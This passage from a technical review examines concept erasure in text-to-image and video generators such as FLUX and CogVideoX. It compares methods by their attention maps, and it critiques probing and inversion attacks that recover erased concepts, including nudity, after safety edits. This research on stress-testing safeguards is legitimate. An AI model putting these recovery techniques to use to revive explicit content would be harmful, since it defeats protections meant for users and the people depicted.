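This baseline is difficult to get right even for image classifiers. The retrained classifier that failed the audit by Jang and colleagues started from a vision transformer trained on the large ImageNet-21K collection. As with birds, the test brought back the class "gas pump", raising accuracy from 0% to between 43% and 99%, depending on the layer. ImageNet-21K covers thousands of everyday categories, so the starting checkpoint had probably learned a great deal about both classes before the retraining left them out. The classifier's failure therefore doesn't show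 how a model never trained on those classes would behave.

Jang and colleagues' test also supplied a strong signal. It added ten times the difference between the original and unlearned values to each selected feature, so a feature that had fallen from 2 to 0.5 would end up at 15.5 rather than returning to 2. Of the 12 unlearning methods they compared, only EU-K, which resets some layers, stayed at 0% at every layer on both datasets. They interpret this result as deletion, but it is equally possible that the reset layers never learned to turn those features into an answer.

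No published study of concept erasure in text-to-image models seems to use a model trained without the concept as a baseline. Rusanovsky and colleagues describe retraining as often infeasible for large models, because developers would have to repeat it for every new problem. They also note that a model may generate unwanted images that were never in its training data. The baseline may therefore score well above zero, and the erased model should be judged by how far it exceeds that score.

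For explicit images, Stable Diffusion 2.0 is an approximate baseline because its training images were filtered, though incompletely. Running TINA+ on it with an empty prompt would take little compute. If it reconstructed explicit images about as often as the erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 do, the 91.7% average would be much weaker evidence that those versions retain the concept. A much lower rate would be the first good evidence that inversion detects knowledge specific to the concept.

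For objects, researchers could train two small diffusion models, one on a labelled collection of images and the other on the same collection without churches. They would erase "church" from the first and run inversion, relearning and the clustering test on both. Each model would need several training runs, because even models trained on identical data differ. The main weakness is that a small model trained on a few categories learns much less about buildings than Stable Diffusion does. It would probably do worse on these tests without having been trained on churches than a large model would, which would exaggerate the erased model's advantage.

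## Attention and activations in erased transformer and video generators

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its U-Net. Newer open generators, such as FLUX.1 from Black Forest Labs, use a transformer instead and have no separate cross-attention layers. A researcher comparing how such a model processes the word "church" before and after an edit must therefore first decide where in the network to look.

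### Text and image in one attention layer

FLUX cuts the noisy latent into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, called an image token. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels gives 4,096 of them. T5, a text encoder trained only on language, supplies one vector for each token of the prompt. CLIP adds a single summary vector, which adjusts the network's layers together with the step number. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, describe how the text and image tokens then pass through 19 dual-stream blocks and 38 single-stream blocks. In a dual-stream block, text and image have their own weight matrices, but the layer joins their queries and keys before it computes attention:

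$$Q = [Q_{\text{text}};\,Q_{\text{image}}], \qquad K = [K_{\text{text}};\,K_{\text{image}}], \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Every token can therefore attend to every other. The part of $A$ where image-token rows meet text-token columns does the job of cross-attention, and the image tokens' attention to each other replaces self-attention. Unlike in a U-Net, the text tokens also attend to the image, so each block changes the text vectors. Stable Diffusion uses the same vector for "church" in every layer and at every step, whereas in FLUX the vector picks up information about the image as it moves through the network, and that information differs from step to step.

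The map for "church" is the word's column of $A$, restricted to the rows for image tokens. Unlike in a U-Net, the softmax also covers the image tokens. Suppose that at one position "church" scores 2 and the prompt's two other tokens score 0. In a U-Net, "church" gets 79% of the weight. If the softmax also includes 4,096 image tokens that score 0, "church" gets 0.18%. If they score −5, it gets 20%. The word's key is identical in all three cases, so a map can fade because the image positions attend more to one another. Dividing by the total weight on text tokens restores the 79% but hides how much the position uses the prompt, so a comparison of two models needs both the normalized weight and the total.

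### Which weights the edits change

UCE's formula needs fixed text vectors, and in FLUX only the vectors that enter the first block stay fixed. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, therefore applied UCE to the embedding layers before the blocks. All 57 blocks keep their original weights, so the argument that the layers which draw the picture are intact is even simpler for FLUX than for the U-Net. The method worked for particular fictional characters, but on basic prompts for nudity it suppressed explicit content in only 27 of 100 images, compared with 90 for GEM, a fine-tuning method. Jiang and colleagues, however, left UCE out of their tests because it removed too much and badly distorted FLUX's images. The two groups probably adapted UCE differently.

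Fine-tuning methods carry over more directly, although the choice of weights to train is different. FLUX predicts a velocity, the direction in which the latent should move between noise and image, and ESD's training target keeps its form, with velocities replacing noise predictions. Grebe and colleagues trained ESD and GEM as LoRA add-ons to query and key matrices. The add-ons have about 7.5 million trainable parameters, but they alter every entry of the matrices they target, which hold roughly 6% of the model's 12 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues also moved ESD and Ablating Concepts to queries and keys, because training the value matrices was numerically unstable.

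An ESD-edited FLUX model therefore corresponds to neither ESD-x nor ESD-u. The edit changes how all tokens attend to one another, including how image tokens attend to other image tokens, but leaves the values and feed-forward layers unchanged. If someone inserted the original model's attention weights at every block and step, the edited model would produce exactly the original image from the same noise. In these models the edit directly changes only the attention weights, so we should expect the maps to look different, and we can't infer from that difference what the other layers have kept.

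### Faded maps in FLUX

Jiang and colleagues compared FLUX's attention maps for the word "breast" before and after erasure. In the original model, attention was concentrated on the matching part of the picture, but in the erased models it progressively vanished during denoising. The researchers conclude that all existing erasure methods for FLUX work by suppressing attention to the target's tokens.

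The methods they cite for this are ESD, Ablating Concepts, EAP (which adds adversarial training) and EraseAnything. At least two of the four were changed to train queries and keys. *EraseAnything* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the first erasure method designed for this kind of model, trains with a term that acts on the attention maps themselves. So the methods agree partly because of how they were trained. The maps also come from a single prompt, and a map can evidently fade for one prompt in a model whose overall behaviour has hardly changed. On 109 prompts likely to produce nudity, the original FLUX and the EAP-edited model each produced it for 44.04%.

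ARCE, the method in *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* (Schechter, Gal and colleagues, 2026), leaves every weight of FLUX frozen and adds one token, the eraser, to the text side of each attention layer. Training adjusts only the eraser's key and a scale factor. It lowers the image tokens' attention to the target's name, averaged over heads, and penalises changes in the attention maps of all other words. During training the eraser carries the target's value vector, and another loss term keeps the model's predictions close to the correct ones for pictures of the target. When someone generates an image, a neutral value vector, such as the one for "person", replaces the target's.

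Schechter and colleagues show attention maps from before and after training. After training, attention moves from the word "Spiderman" to the eraser token, and the picture shows someone else. The model's original weights are unchanged, so it has lost nothing, and removing the eraser token brings Spiderman back. The training procedure illustrates the same point about location and content as the one-position U-Net example, because when the eraser holds the target's value, the network learns to keep drawing Spiderman while the map for his name empties.

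### Nineteen layers and 28 steps

Jiang and colleagues also compared attention in FLUX after EraseAnything with attention in the same model after further training had made it draw the concept again. They recorded the attention weights in all 19 dual-stream blocks at each of 28 denoising steps and averaged them into one score per block. The difference in scores was largest in the first few blocks and the last one for nudity, and in the middle and later blocks for Van Gogh's style. For "soccer" it was spread fairly evenly across the blocks and always positive.

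They suggest that different concepts depend on different stages of the network, which is plausible but goes beyond the measurement. The comparison doesn't include the original model, so the profile can't show where erasure took effect. The further training changed weights in the same 19 blocks, so the peaks may mark where that training had the most influence. The profile also leaves out the 38 single-stream blocks, which make up two thirds of the network.

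The definition of the score is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues describe it as the mean attention over heads, tokens and steps, but each row of $A$ sums to 1, so a mean over all tokens would be the same for every model. They must have averaged over only some of the tokens, perhaps the ones that name the concept, and the profile depends on which ones they used.

### Probing erased video generators

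*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested three erasure methods on three video generators, CogVideoX-2B, CogVideoX-5B and Wan2.2-5B. NegPrompt lists the concept as something to avoid during sampling. SAFREE weakens concept-related signals in the attention layers during generation. T2VUnlearning trains a LoRA add-on and is the only one of the three that changes the weights. The target concepts were ten objects, nudity, and the faces of Barack Obama and Donald Trump.

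PROBE is a version of the learned-embedding test. The original model generates reference videos of the target, 20 for each object and 100 for nudity. With the erased model frozen, the procedure then fits five token vectors so that the model reconstructs those videos from noise. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}},$$

where the first term is the usual denoising error and the second is the squared distance between the clean video that the model predicts and the reference. Xie and colleagues introduced the second term because a token fitted to videos of dogs might learn grass and leashes instead. According to their own derivation, however, the two terms pull the token in almost the same direction and differ by a factor that depends on the noise level. The second term therefore mainly changes how much each noise level counts. It did help,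 raising the nudity rate for CogVideoX-2B after T2VUnlearning from 22.2% to 28.9%.

The table gives each score after erasure and then after probing. The first four rows are percentages from automatic detectors, and the last is an average rating by human judges.

| Test | Original | NegPrompt | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, CogVideoX-2B | 56.2 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 14.5 → 19.5 | 7.4 → 10.3 |
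| Nudity, CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 42.8 → 56.2 | 35.2 → 56.2 | 19.6 → 28.9 |
| Nudity, CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 47.1 → 61.8 | 38.5 → 58.3 | 11.1 → 12.4 |
| Nudity, Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 56.1 → 65.3 | 45.8 → 51.7 | 18.6 → 31.3 |
| Objects, CogVideoX-2B, human rating | 1.34 | 1.22 → 0.84 | 0.66 → 0.79 | 0.70 → 0.52 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that every method leaves some capacity behind and that methods which intervene more deeply leave less. NegPrompt and SAFREE don't change the model's weights, so they must leave all of its capacity in place, which makes them more useful as a check on the test. Yet after SAFREE, probing recovered only 5 of the 42 points that erasure had taken from the objects. We therefore can't infer from the 3-point gain after T2VUnlearning how much the fine-tuning removed.

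The result is better for nudity on CogVideoX-2B, where probing brought both unedited models back to the original rate but the model fine-tuned with T2VUnlearning only a quarter of the way. This is decent evidence that T2VUnlearning does more than the other two methods, but not that it removes the concept, because an edit can also resist recovery by firmly blocking the text signal, as RECE did in the U-Net. General damage to the model may also limit recovery. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that T2VUnlearning often makes a video's main subject disappear or degrade, though the paper is promoting a rival method.

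Human judges disagreed with the detectors about the objects. After probing, their ratings fell for NegPrompt and T2VUnlearning and rose only for SAFREE. For the two faces, which Xie and colleagues tested only with T2VUnlearning, the ratings fell from 0.83 to 0.55 on the smaller CogVideoX model and from 0.35 to 0.13 on the larger one. Agreement between judges was modest (0.34 for objects, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Xie and colleagues attribute the mismatch to known differences between automatic metrics and human judgment. But people can see whether a video shows a church, and their ratings show no recovery of objects or faces for T2VUnlearning, the only one of the three methods that changed the weights. The case for residual capacity after fine-tuning therefore rests mostly on nudity.

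The result depends on where the search starts. The fitted tokens began at the vectors for the concept's own name. When they began at random values, the nudity rate was 19.4%, no higher than the 19.6% without any probing. Both searches used the same reference videos, which counts against the worry that the videos supply the concept. It also suggests that the probe mostly finds small variations on the name that the edit misses. The rate also varied with the number of reference videos, but in no clear pattern. It was 25.6% with 10 videos, 28.9% with 100 and 23.5% with 200.

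Xie and colleagues also scored each frame and found that a suppressed concept can resurface partway through a video. With NegPrompt and SAFREE, nudity scores rose gradually over the frames even before probing, while scores for "parachute" jumped at particular frames. They attribute this to attention between frames, which could carry a surviving trace along the sequence, but they didn't measure any such trace. These models denoise all the frames together, so a late frame isn't computed from finished early ones, and a subject that turns or moves closer could produce the same rise.

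### Diffuse heatmaps

Xie and colleagues show attention heatmaps for several objects from the last layer of the video model, where all positions in all frames attend to one another. After T2VUnlearning, attention to the target is diffuse and unstructured compared with the original. It keeps more of its shape after NegPrompt and SAFREE. With the fitted tokens, compact regions of attention return for all three methods. Xie and colleagues interpret this as the model's internal representations moving back toward the target.

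The heatmaps would look the same if attention simply followed what was in the picture. T2VUnlearning left the fewest recognisable objects, so the word's attention map had little to highlight, and a probe that brings an object back would restore something to highlight. The heatmaps are consistent with the detection scores but add little to them.

They do conflict with the U-Net results. Saha and colleagues found that attention stayed concentrated when erasure succeeded and scattered when it failed, whereas here the most successful method has the most scattered maps. The softmax may explain the difference. In a U-Net, each image position must distribute all its attention over the prompt, so attention to the target's word tends to fall on whatever the model drew in the target's place. In joint attention, a position can attend to the rest of the picture instead. Nobody has tested this explanation,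 and until someone does, neither a diffuse nor a concentrated map should count as a sign of successful erasure in a transformer.

### What carries over from the U-Net

The arguments based on how erasure methods are designed carry over best to transformer and video generators, since edits to queries and keys like those of Grebe and colleagues leave more than 90% of FLUX's parameters unchanged. The evidence from responsiveness partly carries over, since erased FLUX and video models have generated the erased concepts again in several tests.

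Fine-tuning may affect erased transformers differently from erased U-Nets. Earlier studies found that training an erased U-Net on unrelated images could accidentally revive the concept. Schechter and colleagues found that erased concepts didn't reliably return in FLUX. Their figures cover only ARCE, which scored 0.194 on ten concepts with a fine-tuned FLUX and 0.20 with the ordinary one. ARCE doesn't edit the model's weights, so further training has no edits to undo, and these figures are weak evidence about other methods.

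UCE's side effects may also change in generators that use T5. In the U-Net, redirecting "horse" weakened "jockey", probably because CLIP gives them overlapping vectors. Jiang and colleagues encoded 50 pairs of prompts with and without nudity, averaged the differences within pairs, and searched each encoder's vocabulary for the words closest to the result. The search returned "nude" and "naked" for CLIP, but "matter", "taking" and "according" for T5. If overlap between T5 vectors doesn't follow meaning, an edit at the text embedding may spare related concepts but also miss paraphrases.

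Almost no studies compare hidden activations in these models. The FLUX pilot by Shi and colleagues gave a nearly null result, and there seem to be no matched-input comparisons or linear probes for erased transformers. A probe would need more care here than in a U-Net. After an edit to queries and keys, the text tokens still enter the first block with the T5 vector for "church" intact, so a classifier trained on them would succeed even if the image tokens had lost the concept. The image tokens would have to be probed separately, though even they take in a little of the text at every block.
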